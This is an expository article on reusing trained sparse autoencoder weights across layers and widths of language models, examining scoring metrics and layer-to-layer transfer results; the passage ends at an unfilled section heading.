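# Reusing trained sparse autoencoders across layers and widths

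## Sparse autoencoders and why their weights might be reusable

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into pieces a person can understand. A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, called the activation vector, and revises the list layer by layer. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because each one tends to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents each property as a direction in the space rather than as one coordinate, and the directions overlap because there are more properties than dimensions. Researchers use an SAE to look for those directions. It rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large learned list, which is why a trained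 SAE is also called a dictionary.

Each dictionary has one size and covers one place in the model. Following a computation through the whole model requires a dictionary for every layer, often at several sizes, and each one is normally trained from random weights. This seems wasteful, because neighbouring layers hold similar vectors, and a small and a large dictionary for the same layer describe the same data. Reuse means carrying something over from an existing dictionary in the hope of needing less training.

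### What the network computes

Take an activation vector $x$ with $n$ numbers. In the notation of Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024), in *Group-SAE*, the encoder turns it into $m$ values and the decoder turns those back into an approximation of $x$:

$$f(x) = \sigma\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d\, f(x) + b_d$$

Each of the $m$ hidden units is a latent. Its row in $W_e$ sets which activations switch it on, and its column in $W_d$ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The biases $b_e$ and $b_d$ are constant offsets. The number $m$ is the dictionary's width, and $m/n$ is the expansion factor, typically 16 or 32 in the work on reuse. A feature is a property that the language model itself represents. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes latents from features because a learned direction may not match anything the model uses.

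Without a further constraint the network could spread each activation over thousands of latents and explain nothing. The original training loss therefore adds a penalty on the total size of the latent values to the squared reconstruction error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f(x)\|_1$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active latents but a worse reconstruction. The encoder function $\sigma$ has three common versions. ReLU sets negative values to zero and relies on the penalty for sparsity, but the penalty also shrinks every active latent toward zero. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values for each token and sets the rest to zero, so it doesn't need the penalty. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and leaves values above it unchanged. Its penalty depends on the number of active latents instead of their size.

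When a sparse autoencoder is trained from random weights, many latents stop firing early and never recover. These dead latents use compute but contribute nothing. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million latents by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error. A copied dictionary starts with latents that fire on real activations, at least on the layer where it was trained, but only an experiment can show whether they keep firing on another layer.

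### What a full set costs

The two matrices hold $n \times m$ weights each. For Llama-3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model with activation vectors of 4,096 numbers, an expansion factor of 32 gives

$$2 \times 4096 \times (32 \times 4096) \approx 1.07 \text{ billion weights}$$

for a single layer. The model has 32 layers, so one dictionary per layer comes to about 34 billion weights, more than four times the size of the model under study. A second width, or a second site within each layer, adds to that.

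Training SAEs once took much less compute. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes training runs on 5 to 50 million activation vectors that finished in under an hour on one graphics card. A year later, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained more than 400 SAEs on the Gemma 2 models, covering every layer of the two smaller ones. They used 4 billion tokens for each of the narrowest dictionaries (about 16,000 latents), 16 billion for the widest (about a million) and 8 billion for those in between. The whole project took over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, and the stored activations filled about 20 pebibytes of disk.

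A wider dictionary takes more compute to train because it has more weights and needs more tokens. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens a dictionary needs before its error stops improving grows roughly as the 0.6th power of its width on GPT-2 small, and slightly faster on GPT-4. Doubling the width therefore doubles the weights and raises the token requirement by about half, which roughly triples the compute. They add that this relation must break down at some width, because otherwise each latent would have almost no data to learn from.

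Ghilardi and colleagues write the compute needed to train one dictionary for each of a model's $L$ layers as $A + LT$, where $A$ is the compute for running the language model to produce activations and $T$ is the compute for training one dictionary on them. $A$ appears only once because a single pass through the model yields activations for all layers. Every form of reuse is meant to reduce some part of this sum.

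### How researchers score a dictionary

Training a dictionary with less compute is only a saving if the result is about as good, and there is no agreed measure of dictionary quality. The common measures have different shortcomings, so it helps to look at specific numbers.

The CE-loss score measures how well the language model still predicts text when the reconstruction takes the place of the real activation. CE stands for cross-entropy, the model's next-token loss (lower is better):

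$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{CE}_{\text{zero}} - \text{CE}_{\text{SAE}}}{\text{CE}_{\text{zero}} - \text{CE}_{\text{model}}}$$

Suppose the untouched model has a loss of 3.0, setting the activation to zero raises it to 11.0, and the reconstruction gives 3.2. The score is 7.8/8.0, or 0.975. Such a high score can be misleading, because zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. Gao and colleagues' 16-million-latent dictionary scored 98.2% on this measure, yet GPT-4 with the reconstruction spliced in had the loss of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. The score also depends on the baseline. If replacing the activation with its average, instead of zero, raised the loss only to 7.0, the same reconstruction would score 0.95. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, warn against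 comparing scores that use different baselines. Ghilardi and colleagues avoid the baseline by reporting the relative rise in loss, written ΔCE, which in this example is 0.2/3.0, or 6.7%.

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations. It is computed from the activation vectors alone, without the language model's output. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 50 from their mean and the reconstruction has an average squared error of 6, the FVU is 0.12. *Group-SAE* defines FVU with squared lengths in its main text but gives the training loss with unsquared lengths in its appendix. An FVU of 0.12 with squared lengths is about 0.35 with unsquared ones. FVU values can be compared safely within one study, but comparing them across studies requires checking that the definitions match.

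A high-variance direction can also have little effect on a model's predictions. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Braun and colleagues in which a standard dictionary had 593 latents clustered around one high-variance direction. Scrambling that direction at every token except the first barely changed the model's predictions.

L0 is the average number of latents active per token. With TopK, L0 equals $k$. Ghilardi and colleagues set $k$ to 128, so in the dictionary for their smallest model, about 1% of the 12,288 latents are active on each token. A comparison between two dictionaries is fair only at similar L0, since allowing more active latents makes reconstruction easier.

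To ask whether two dictionaries learned the same directions, researchers use the mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS). For each decoder column $a_k$ of dictionary A, find the column of B that points most nearly the same way, and average the cosines:

$$\text{MMCS}(A, B) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \max_{l}\, \cos(a_k, b_l)$$

A value of 1 means that every direction in A has an identical direction in B. The order matters. If a larger dictionary B contains all of a small dictionary A, then MMCS(A, B) is 1, but MMCS(B, A) can be far lower. Even two sets of 12,288 random directions in 768 dimensions would score around 0.14, because each direction has so many candidates to match.

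These numbers don't measure whether a person can understand the latents. To test that, one language model writes a description of a latent from examples, and another uses the description to predict which passages activate the latent (detection) or to judge whether marked tokens are the ones that activate it (fuzzing). These scores deserve some suspicion. In controls reviewed by Shi and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues froze parts of a dictionary at their random starting values and trained the rest. The result scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for full training. If a reused dictionary matches a fresh one on such a test, that is therefore fairly weak evidence that it is as good.

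### Why neighbouring layers look alike

The case for reuse across layers begins with how transformers, the networks behind current language models, pass information along. A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes an update and adds it:

$$x^{(\ell+1)} = x^{(\ell)} + g\big(x^{(\ell)}, \theta^{(\ell)}\big)$$

where $g$ is the layer's computation and $\theta^{(\ell)}$ its weights. The running total is the residual stream. Unrolled, the final vector is the original token embedding plus the sum of all the updates. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, reason from this that if each update is small next to the running total, the vector changes slowly with depth, and they measure how slowly with the angular distance:

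$$d(x, y) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}\right)$$

The scale runs from 0 (same direction) through 0.5 (perpendicular) to 1 (opposite). A distance of 0.1 is an angle of 18 degrees, or a cosine of 0.95, and a distance of 0.2 is 36 degrees, or a cosine of about 0.81. For example, a layer moves the current vector by just over 0.1 if it adds an update that is perpendicular to the vector and one third as long.

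Across seven models of 2.7 to 70 billion parameters, Gromov and colleagues found the smallest distances among the deeper layers, with the last layer a clear exception. They wanted to delete layers, and could remove up to about half of Llama-2-70B's before its scores on question-answering tests collapsed. But next-token loss got steadily worse with each layer removed, and any removal hurt mathematical reasoning. So the layers contributed to the output even where their input and output vectors were nearly parallel.

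*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) explains how both can be true. When the update is short relative to the stream, adjacent states stay close whatever the layer computes. A direction that one layer writes stays in the sum until a later layer cancels it, so, as Shi and colleagues point out, separate dictionaries for each layer can learn the same direction repeatedly. Reusing a dictionary is meant to avoid this duplication. But the new material in each update may be exactly what an interpreter cares about, and an old dictionary may have no column for it.

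The amount of new material depends on the model. Most direct tests of reuse use Pythia, a family of small open models whose neighbouring layers are not very similar. The layer groupings published by Ghilardi and colleagues imply that the two most similar layers are about 0.19 apart (34 degrees) in Pythia-160M and about 0.14 apart (25 degrees) in Pythia-1B. At 34 degrees, nearly a third of the later vector's squared length is perpendicular to the earlier vector. The old dictionary may well cover part of that perpendicular component, since it has directions for many properties besides those active on the token in question, but we cannot tell from the angle alone.

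The argument also depends on the ordinary residual design. *DepthBench* (2026) compares architectures and finds that deep layers become increasingly similar in most of them, but stay distinct under three newer schemes for connecting layers (HC, mHC and AttnRes). If such designs spread, researchers will need to measure the similarity between neighbouring layers before reusing autoencoder weights.

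### Three things one can keep

The most limited form of reuse takes only the starting weights from a trained dictionary. A researcher copies one layer's dictionary and trains the copy on activations from an adjacent layer. Ghilardi and colleagues tested this in both directions in 2024. All the weights can change during training, and each layer still ends up with its own dictionary. The copy may need fewer training tokens, which would reduce $T$ for each layer initialized this way. The activation term $A$ is harder to reduce, because any layer trained from scratch still needs the full amount of text.

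A whole dictionary can also be shared across layers, by grouping the layers by angular distance and training one SAE on the activations from each group. With $G$ groups, total compute drops from $A + LT$ to $A + GT$. There are also fewer latents to label, and labeling can cost thousands of dollars. However, the same weights have to suit every layer in a group, with no later training to adapt them to any one layer.

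Reuse across widths makes a trained narrow dictionary part of a larger one at the same layer by adding new latents. The saving would come from lowering $T$ for the wide dictionary, which needs the most tokens, and from not training each size separately. The residual-stream argument concerns similarity between layers, so it does not support reuse across widths. This kind of reuse depends on whether the narrow dictionary's latents still belong in a wide one, which is doubtful in at least some cases because one broad latent is often replaced by several more specific ones as the width grows (feature splitting).

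## Starting a layer's dictionary from its neighbour's

The residual stream has the same number of dimensions at every layer of a transformer, so the matrices of one layer's dictionary already have the right shape for the next layer. In *Accelerating Sparse Autoencoder Training via Layer-Wise Transfer Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) copied dictionaries between adjacent layers and trained them further on the new layer, which they call fine-tuning. In forward transfer, the dictionary for layer $i$ starts from the weights of the dictionary for layer $i-1$, and they write the result as $\text{SAE}_{i \leftarrow i-1}$. In backward transfer, it starts from the dictionary for layer $i+1$, and they write the result as $\text{SAE}_{i \leftarrow i+1}$. A dictionary trained from scratch is $\text{SAE}_i$.

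Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) had already reused dictionaries between models. In *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, they applied dictionaries trained on a base model, unchanged, to the chat-tuned version of the same model. On Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the loss was about as good as with the chat model's own dictionary. The transfer failed on Gemma v1 2B, and on the under 1% of activations with abnormally large norms, such as those at the marker that opens a text. Transfer between neighbouring layers is a harder test because the layers differ by a whole step of computation, whereas a base model and its chat version are variants of one network compared at the same layer.

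### The procedure

For a model with 12 layers numbered 0 to 11, Ghilardi and colleagues propose the following schedule.

1. Train a dictionary from scratch for every second layer. For forward transfer these are the even layers, and for backward transfer the odd ones.
2. For each remaining layer, copy the weights of the dictionary one layer earlier (forward) or one layer later (backward).
3. Train the copy on activations from its own layer.
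4. Stop when the loss reaches a chosen value or the compute budget runs out.

Every copy in this schedule is made directly from a dictionary trained from scratch, so errors cannot build up along a chain of copies. Each latent also keeps its index. Latent 500 in the copy began as latent 500 in the source, which makes it easy to check later how it changed.

Ghilardi and colleagues did not follow this schedule in their experiment. They trained all 12 dictionaries from scratch, then made 11 forward copies (for layers 1 to 11) and 11 backward copies (for layers 0 to 10). This takes more compute than ordinary training, but it allows every copy to be compared with a dictionary trained from scratch on the same layer. They also used fixed checkpoints instead of a stopping rule, so step 4 remains a suggestion.

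Ghilardi and colleagues used Pythia-160M, which has activation vectors of 768 numbers and 85 million weights outside its embeddings. An expansion factor of 8 gives each dictionary 6,144 latents. They took activations from the residual stream at the end of each layer, on text from the Pile, a large public training corpus. They trained each from-scratch dictionary on 1 billion tokens at a learning rate of 3e-5, and each copy on up to 500 million tokens at 1e-5, saving a checkpoint every 100 million. With 4,096 tokens per batch, a from-scratch dictionary gets about 244,000 weight updates and a fully fine-tuned copy about 122,000.

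The dictionaries used JumpReLU, but with a penalty of weight 1.0 on the total size of the latent values. This penalty doesn't fix L0 in advance, so a copy and a from-scratch dictionary can end up with different numbers of active latents, which matters when comparing them.

### Using the neighbour's dictionary unchanged

Before any fine-tuning, Ghilardi and colleagues applied each of the 12 dictionaries to the activations of every layer and computed the CE-loss score for all 144 combinations. They found that the dictionaries transferred partially to adjacent layers, but potentially not reliably enough for downstream use. Their later *Group-SAE* adds that reconstruction gets worse as the layers get further apart, and that this decline goes with larger angular distance.

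A dictionary also reconstructed the preceding layer's activations better than the following layer's. Ghilardi and colleagues attribute transfer between neighbouring layers to the small angular distance between them, but that can't explain this asymmetry, because the distance is the same in both directions.

The additive structure of the residual stream is a likelier explanation. A dictionary for layer 7 needs latents for layer 6's output as well as for layer 7's own update, so it probably has most of the latents needed to reconstruct layer 6's output. A dictionary for layer 6 has not been trained on layer 7's update. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Lerner, Balcells and colleagues compared latents in adjacent layers and found that many pass through from one layer to the next. Others in the later layer behave roughly like logical combinations of earlier ones, or become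 more specialized. These findings fit the explanation, because the later dictionary would share the latents that pass through and also need latents for the new combinations. Differences in activation magnitude between layers might also favour one direction of transfer, and nobody has separated the two effects.

### Reading the normalized score

To measure what fine-tuning adds, Ghilardi and colleagues rescale the CE-loss score (CES) between two reference points. The lower one is the neighbour's dictionary without any fine-tuning, and the upper one is the dictionary trained from scratch on the layer in question:

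$$\text{CES}_{i,j} = \frac{\text{CES}\big(\text{SAE}_{i\leftarrow j}(x_i)\big) - \text{CES}\big(\text{SAE}_j(x_i)\big)}{\text{CES}\big(\text{SAE}_i(x_i)\big) - \text{CES}\big(\text{SAE}_j(x_i)\big)}$$

Here $x_i$ is the activation at layer $i$, and $j$ is the layer that supplied the starting weights. A value of 0 means that fine-tuning did not improve the copy, 1 means that the fine-tuned copy matched the dictionary trained from scratch, and above 1 means that the copy scored higher.

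The score is easy to misread, because its unit is the gap between the two reference points and that gap varies from layer to layer. Take two invented layers where the from-scratch dictionary scores 0.980. At layer A the neighbour's unchanged dictionary scores only 0.600, and fine-tuning lifts it to 0.960. The normalized score is 0.360/0.380, or 0.947. At layer B the neighbour's dictionary already scores 0.970, and fine-tuning lifts it to 0.975. The normalized score is 0.005/0.010, or 0.5. Layer B looks like a failure next to layer A, yet its copy ends up 0.005 short of the from-scratch dictionary while layer A's is 0.020 short. In general,

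$$\text{shortfall} = (1 - \text{normalized score}) \times (\text{from-scratch score} - \text{neighbour's score})$$

so a low value is only bad news when the neighbour's dictionary was poor to begin with.

### What fine-tuning achieved

The normalized scores from Ghilardi and colleagues are as follows, by the layer that received the copy and the number of tokens of fine-tuning.

| Layer | Forward, 100M | Forward, 300M | Forward, 500M | Backward, 100M | Backward, 300M | Backward, 500M |
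|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | – | 0.988 | 0.991 | 0.997 |
| 1 | 0.962 | 0.969 | 0.972 | 0.927 | 0.945 | 0.951 |
| 2 | 0.960 | 0.971 | 0.975 | 0.964 | 0.972 | 0.975 |
| 3 | 0.983 | 1.000 | 1.005 | 1.052 | 1.084 | 1.098 |
| 4 | 0.920 | 0.941 | 0.946 | 0.803 | 0.823 | 0.827 |
| 5 | 0.865 | 0.877 | 0.881 | 0.375 | 0.412 | 0.425 |
| 6 | 0.439 | 0.475 | 0.488 | 0.801 | 0.808 | 0.814 |
| 7 | 0.955 | 0.981 | 0.991 | 1.044 | 1.049 | 1.056 |
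| 8 | 0.948 | 0.960 | 0.964 | 0.920 | 0.913 | 0.913 |
| 9 | 0.858 | 0.911 | 0.929 | 1.005 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| 10 | 0.944 | 0.972 | 0.981 | 0.939 | 0.965 | 0.976 |
| 11 | 1.003 | 1.005 | 1.006 | – | – | – |

Most of the gap closes within the first 100 million tokens, when the median layer reaches 0.948 for forward transfer and 0.939 for backward. Another 400 million tokens raise the medians to 0.972 and 0.975. Scores for most layers keep rising with more fine-tuning, but backward transfer into layers 8 and 9 ends slightly below its level at 100 million tokens, although Ghilardi and colleagues describe the scores as rising constantly.

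The early checkpoints may understate what a short run can do. In this setup, the learning rate stays constant until the last fifth of a run, then falls. In a 500-million-token run, it starts to fall at 400 million tokens, so the 100-million-token checkpoint is saved before any decay. A run planned to end at 100 million tokens would include its own decay and might score a little higher.

The two low outliers, 0.488 for forward transfer into layer 6 and 0.425 for backward transfer into layer 5, involve the same pair of layers. Ghilardi and colleagues report that in both cases the neighbour's unchanged dictionary, the fine-tuned copy and the from-scratch dictionary have nearly identical CE-loss scores. This is the situation of layer B in the example. On this measure, a researcher could have skipped the fine-tuning, so the pair best suited to reuse has the lowest values in the table. The middling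 values are harder to interpret. Backward transfer reached only 0.827 into layer 4 and 0.814 into layer 6, and Ghilardi and colleagues don't explain either value. Such a value can come from a small gap or from a copy that fell short.

The highest value, 1.098 for backward transfer into layer 3, needs the same caution. It means that the copy beat the from-scratch dictionary by about a tenth of the gap, which would be a gain of 0.005 if the gap were 0.05. The tables also give only one number per layer and checkpoint, with no spread across random seeds, so a result such as 1.005 is indistinguishable from a tie.

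At the final checkpoint, 4 of the 22 copies scored above 1 and 18 scored below. Ghilardi and colleagues write in their abstract that fine-tuning "not only maintains but often improves" the quality of the learned representations. For next-token performance, the table better supports a weaker claim, that fine-tuning usually comes close to maintaining it.

### Forward or backward

Ghilardi and colleagues conclude from scores averaged over layers that backward transfer gives consistently better reconstruction than forward transfer. This agrees with the results before fine-tuning, when a dictionary copied backward already does better on the new layer than one copied forward.

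The normalized scores do not show the same advantage. Averaged over the layers each direction covers, forward transfer ends at 0.92 and backward at 0.91. Both results can hold if the backward copy starts closer to the from-scratch dictionary, because the same normalized score leaves a smaller shortfall when the initial gap is smaller.

The averages, however, cover different layers. The forward average covers layers 1 to 11, the backward average covers layers 0 to 10, and the from-scratch average covers all 12. In *Group-SAE*, Ghilardi and colleagues exclude the last layer from every group and give it its own dictionary, because its reconstruction error follows a distinct pattern in all the Pythia models they studied. The backward average leaves that layer out, which may account for some of backward transfer's apparent advantage. Restricting the comparison to layers 1 to 10 would show whether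 it does.

The direction of transfer also determines which layers get a copy. Under the alternate-layer schedule, forward transfer fills in layers 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, whose normalized scores average 0.964 after 500 million tokens. Backward transfer fills in layers 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, which average 0.917. Neither set includes the low outlier for its direction. Backward transfer beat training from scratch only at layers 3 and 7, which the backward schedule would train from scratch anyway, so all six of its copies on this model would score slightly below a from-scratch dictionary. Two of the forward schedule's copies, at layers 3 and 11, would score marginally above one.

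The last layer is unlike the others, so a practical argument for the backward schedule is that it trains this layer from scratch in a model with an even number of layers. But the second-to-last layer then has to start from the last layer's dictionary. By the normalized score, neither transfer caused trouble in Pythia-160M: forward transfer from layer 10 into layer 11 reached 1.006, and backward transfer from layer 11 into layer 10 reached 0.976.

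### Results on the circuit tasks

Good reconstruction does not guarantee that the latents are useful for explaining behaviour, so Ghilardi and colleagues tested the dictionaries on three tasks often used to trace circuits, the parts of a model that produce a particular answer. In indirect object identification, the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. In the greater-than task, it has to complete a span of years with a later year, and in subject-verb agreement, it has to pick the verb form that matches the subject. Each example pairs a prompt with a correct and a wrong answer, and the measure $m$ is the model's raw score (logit) for the correct answer minus its score for the wrong one.

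The test first ranks the latents by their effect on $m$, which is the change in $m$ when a latent's value is replaced with the value it takes in the contrasting case. Measuring this directly takes a separate run of the model for each latent. Ghilardi and colleagues instead approximated it with attribution patching, which multiplies the slope of $m$ with respect to the latent by the change in the latent's value. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all latents together.

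They then kept only the $N$ highest-ranked latents, call them $C$, and set the others to their average values. Faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that survives:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where $m(M)$ is the result for the untouched model and $m(\emptyset)$ the result with every latent at its average. Completeness uses the same formula with the selection reversed, so that the top latents go to their averages and the rest stay. Suppose the untouched model prefers the correct answer by 3.0, and by 0.5 with all latents averaged. If the top latents alone give 2.5, faithfulness is 0.8. If the preference drops to 1.0 when only the top latents are averaged out, completeness is 0.2, and here low is good, since it means that those latents were necessary. For faithfulness $N$ ran from 123 to 492, which is 2 to 8% of the dictionary.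 For completeness it ran from 4 to 100.

Both forward and backward copies had better average scores across layers and values of $N$ than dictionaries trained from scratch at every checkpoint, and the two directions differed little. Ghilardi and colleagues plot these scores but do not tabulate them.

This is the best evidence that copying does more than save training, and it's a little surprising because most copies were slightly worse at preserving next-token loss. The missing layers probably don't explain the improvement, since the forward copies leave out layer 0 and the backward copies leave out layer 11, yet both did better. The copies may concentrate the relevant information in fewer latents, or they may have done better because they had more training. All three tasks are also narrow. They use a short prompt with two candidate answers, so they test a small part of a dictionary of 6,144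 latents, and they don't show whether the latents describe the new layer or still mean what they did in the old one.

### Whether the comparison is fair

By the last checkpoint, a copied dictionary has trained on 1.5 billion tokens, 1 billion on the neighbouring layer and 500 million on its own, while the from-scratch dictionary has trained on 1 billion. This difference doesn't matter to someone who wants a dictionary for every layer, because they need the neighbour's dictionary anyway and the copy adds only its own fine-tuning. But it does matter for the claim that copies can be better. Ghilardi and colleagues could have tested that claim by training each from-scratch dictionary for another 500 million tokens on its own layer at the lower learning rate. If that also raised its scores, the values above 1 and the better circuit results would reflect longer training rather than anything the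 neighbouring layer contributed.

The learning rate also complicates the comparison, because fine-tuning ran at a third of the original rate, and training at a lower rate often improves a network whatever its starting point. Ghilardi and colleagues kept all such settings fixed, and name the sparsity penalty and the expansion factor as the ones that most need varying. The sparsity penalty also affects L0, and a copy that settles at a higher L0 than the from-scratch dictionary will find it easier to reconstruct activations. They report L0 but did not tune the penalty to make it equal for the two dictionaries.

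The claim about speed lacks a more basic comparison. The tables compare a copy after 100 million tokens with a from-scratch dictionary after 1 billion, but they omit the from-scratch dictionary's score at 100 million. If that dictionary had already reached 95% of its final quality by then, a copy with a normalized score near 0.95 would have saved almost no training. Measuring the head start requires the learning curves of both runs.

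Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, made that comparison for a related kind of warm start. They moved a dictionary from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M through a learned map between the two models' activations, then trained it further. To reach about 90% explained variance (one minus the FVU), the warm-started dictionary needed 30 to 50% less compute than one starting from random weights, even including the compute for the map. Its decoder directions also rotated less during training than those of the randomly initialized dictionary, so they began closer to their final positions. Since a dictionary from a different model saves compute, one from the next layer of the same model plausibly does too. But the saving is much smaller than the tenfold reduction in tokens that the comparison between 100 million and 1 billion suggests.

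*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tests a classical form of dictionary learning, which alternates between fitting the sparse codes and updating the directions. A recovery score measures how well the method recovers the data's 100 underlying variables. Starting from the decoder of a TopK autoencoder, the method's score rose from 0.87 to 0.94 within 5 rounds of updates. Starting from random directions, it began at 0.30 and took about 50 rounds to reach 0.94. Both runs converged to the same optimum, so the warm start affected only the speed. An SAE trained by gradient descent on a language model could behave differently, but the result is a reason to run the missing control before crediting copied weights with better dictionaries.

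### Larger models and longer chains

Nobody appears to have repeated the layer-to-layer experiment on a larger model or a different architecture in 2025 or 2026. In *Group-SAE*, which covers models up to Pythia-1B, Ghilardi and colleagues cite their transfer result but don't extend it, and instead share one dictionary among several layers. The case for copying between layers therefore rests on one model of 160 million parameters, one dictionary size and one site within the layer. Ghilardi and colleagues expect the benefit to grow with model size but say they haven't tested this.

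The closest evidence on a somewhat larger scale comes from copying dictionaries between training checkpoints instead of between layers. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) trained dictionaries for many successive checkpoints of a model, always at the same layer, and started each one from the dictionary for the previous checkpoint. On Pythia-410M, the first dictionary was trained on 300 million tokens, the next four on 5 million each, and the rest on 15 million each. The last dictionary behaved much like one trained in the ordinary way on the final checkpoint, and it converged considerably faster. Running a chain in reverse, from the last checkpoint to the first, showed the same overall pattern of feature development.

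This chain had dozens of links, so starting each dictionary from the previous one can work many times in a row. If the same held across layers, a researcher could train one dictionary from scratch and pass it through the whole model, instead of training a new one from scratch at every second layer. But steps between layers differ in size from steps between checkpoints. Xu and colleagues argue that with a small enough learning rate, each update to the model moves its activations only slightly. This motivates their method but doesn't guarantee small changes between their checkpoints, which lie up to thousands of updates apart. Nothing comparable limits how much a layer adds to the residual stream, and the steps between layers in Pythia-160M are large. A chain across layers would also carry its oldest latents through every change in what the model represents, from single words near the input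 to predictions near the output.

Dictionary width could matter as much as model size. A latent that fires once in a million tokens gets about 100 examples in a fine-tuning run of 100 million tokens, which is not many for adjusting its direction to a new layer. A dictionary of 6,144 latents probably has few that rare, because each has to cover something fairly common, but one with a million latents would have many. The 100 million tokens that were nearly enough in Pythia-160M may therefore fall well short for the widest dictionaries, where a saving would be most valuable.

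A test on larger models no longer requires training the source dictionaries first. The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (2025) accompanies a public release of SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. A researcher could copy one layer's released dictionary, fine-tune it on the next layer and compare the result with the dictionary released for that layer. To get the from-scratch learning curve as well, the researcher would need one new training run from random weights on that layer.

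## Adapting copied weights to a different activation space

A copied dictionary has the right shape for the next layer, but that layer's vectors may be longer, have a different average, and represent the same feature along a slightly different direction. In the layer-to-layer experiments, fine-tuning closed most of the gap within 100 million tokens. Some of that training may have made corrections that a researcher could calculate beforehand from a sample of activations.

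### What can be wrong before training resumes

Suppose a feature lies along the unit vector $v$ in the new layer, and the copied decoder column $u$ has a cosine of 0.9 with it, an angle of 26 degrees. When the feature is present at strength $a$, it contributes $av$ to the activation. The closest point to $av$ on the line through $u$ is $0.9a\,u$, which leaves a squared error of

$$\|av - 0.9a\,u\|^2 = a^2(1 - 0.9^2) = 0.19\,a^2$$

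If a copied decoder direction has a cosine of 0.9 with the feature's direction in the new activation space, that latent leaves 19% of the feature's variance unexplained, however well the encoder works. At a cosine of 0.95 about 10% is unexplained, and at 0.99 about 2%. Other latents can cover some of the missing part, but each one adds to L0 or, in a TopK dictionary, takes a slot that another feature may need.

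A change of scale can make a copied latent fire too rarely or too often, because its threshold was set for the old layer. Suppose a JumpReLU latent has a threshold of 2, and its encoder row gives a value of 3 on the old layer when the feature is present and about 1 when it is absent, because other features overlap with it. If the new layer's vectors are half as long, these values fall to 1.5 and 0.5, and the latent never fires. If the vectors are three times as long, the values rise to 9 and 3, and it fires on every token. A latent that never fires is harder to repair, since it gets little or no training signal from the reconstruction error. ReLU dictionaries have the same problem, because a negative encoder bias works as a threshold. TopK only compares latents with one another, so a uniform change of scale barely affects the selection as long as the encoder biases are small.

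Scale may change only modestly between adjacent layers. An update that is perpendicular to the residual stream vector and a third as long makes the vector only 5% longer, which matters only for values close to the threshold. Ten such updates in a row make it about 70% longer, so scale is a bigger concern when the layers are far apart.

The average activation can also move. The encoder subtracts the bias $b_d$, which is normally close to that average. If the average moves by a vector $\delta$, the value computed for each latent shifts on every token by the dot product of its encoder row with $\delta$. If the row has length 1 and a cosine of 0.5 with a shift of length 2, the value rises by 1, which is enough to lift the background value of 1 in the example above to the threshold.

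### Correcting the weights before training

The simplest remedy is to put both sets of activations on the same scale. In *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, Kissane and colleagues scaled activations to an average length of $\sqrt{n}$, which is 64 for Mistral-7B's vectors of 4,096 numbers. If the new vectors are $c$ times as long, one can instead rescale the weights by dividing $W_e$ by $c$ and multiplying $W_d$ and $b_d$ by $c$. The latent values then stay in their old range, so the old thresholds still apply.

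Adding the difference between the two layers' average activations to the bias $b_d$ corrects the offset by recentring the dictionary. A researcher can also adjust each threshold until the latent fires as often as it did on the old layer. This assumes the feature is equally common in both layers, and it requires a very large sample for a latent that fires once in a million tokens.

Neither step changes the directions. For that, Chen and colleagues fit two affine maps, each a matrix multiplication plus a constant. One takes an activation $h$ from the new space down to the old one, and the other goes back up:

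$$T_\downarrow(h) = P_\downarrow h + b_\downarrow, \qquad T_\uparrow(x) = P_\uparrow x + b_\uparrow$$

To apply the old dictionary to $h$, send $h$ down, run the dictionary, and send the reconstruction back up. Because both maps are affine, they merge with the dictionary's own matrices. The result is an ordinary dictionary for the new space:

$$f'(h) = \sigma(W_e' h + b_e'), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d' f'(h) + b_d'$$

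$$W_e' = W_e P_\downarrow, \qquad b_e' = b_e + W_e(b_\downarrow - b_d)$$

$$W_d' = P_\uparrow W_d, \qquad b_d' = P_\uparrow b_d + b_\uparrow$$

The encoder no longer subtracts $b_d$ first, because $b_e'$ already includes that subtraction. The merged dictionary gives exactly the same output as the three separate steps, and each latent keeps its index and threshold. The corrections for scale and offset are special cases in which the matrices only multiply by a constant.

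The algebra fails if the dictionary requires activations normalized token by token, because dividing each vector by its own length is not an affine operation. OpenAI's published GPT-2 dictionaries use this kind of normalization, so Chen and colleagues trained their own.

### Mapping dictionaries between models of different sizes

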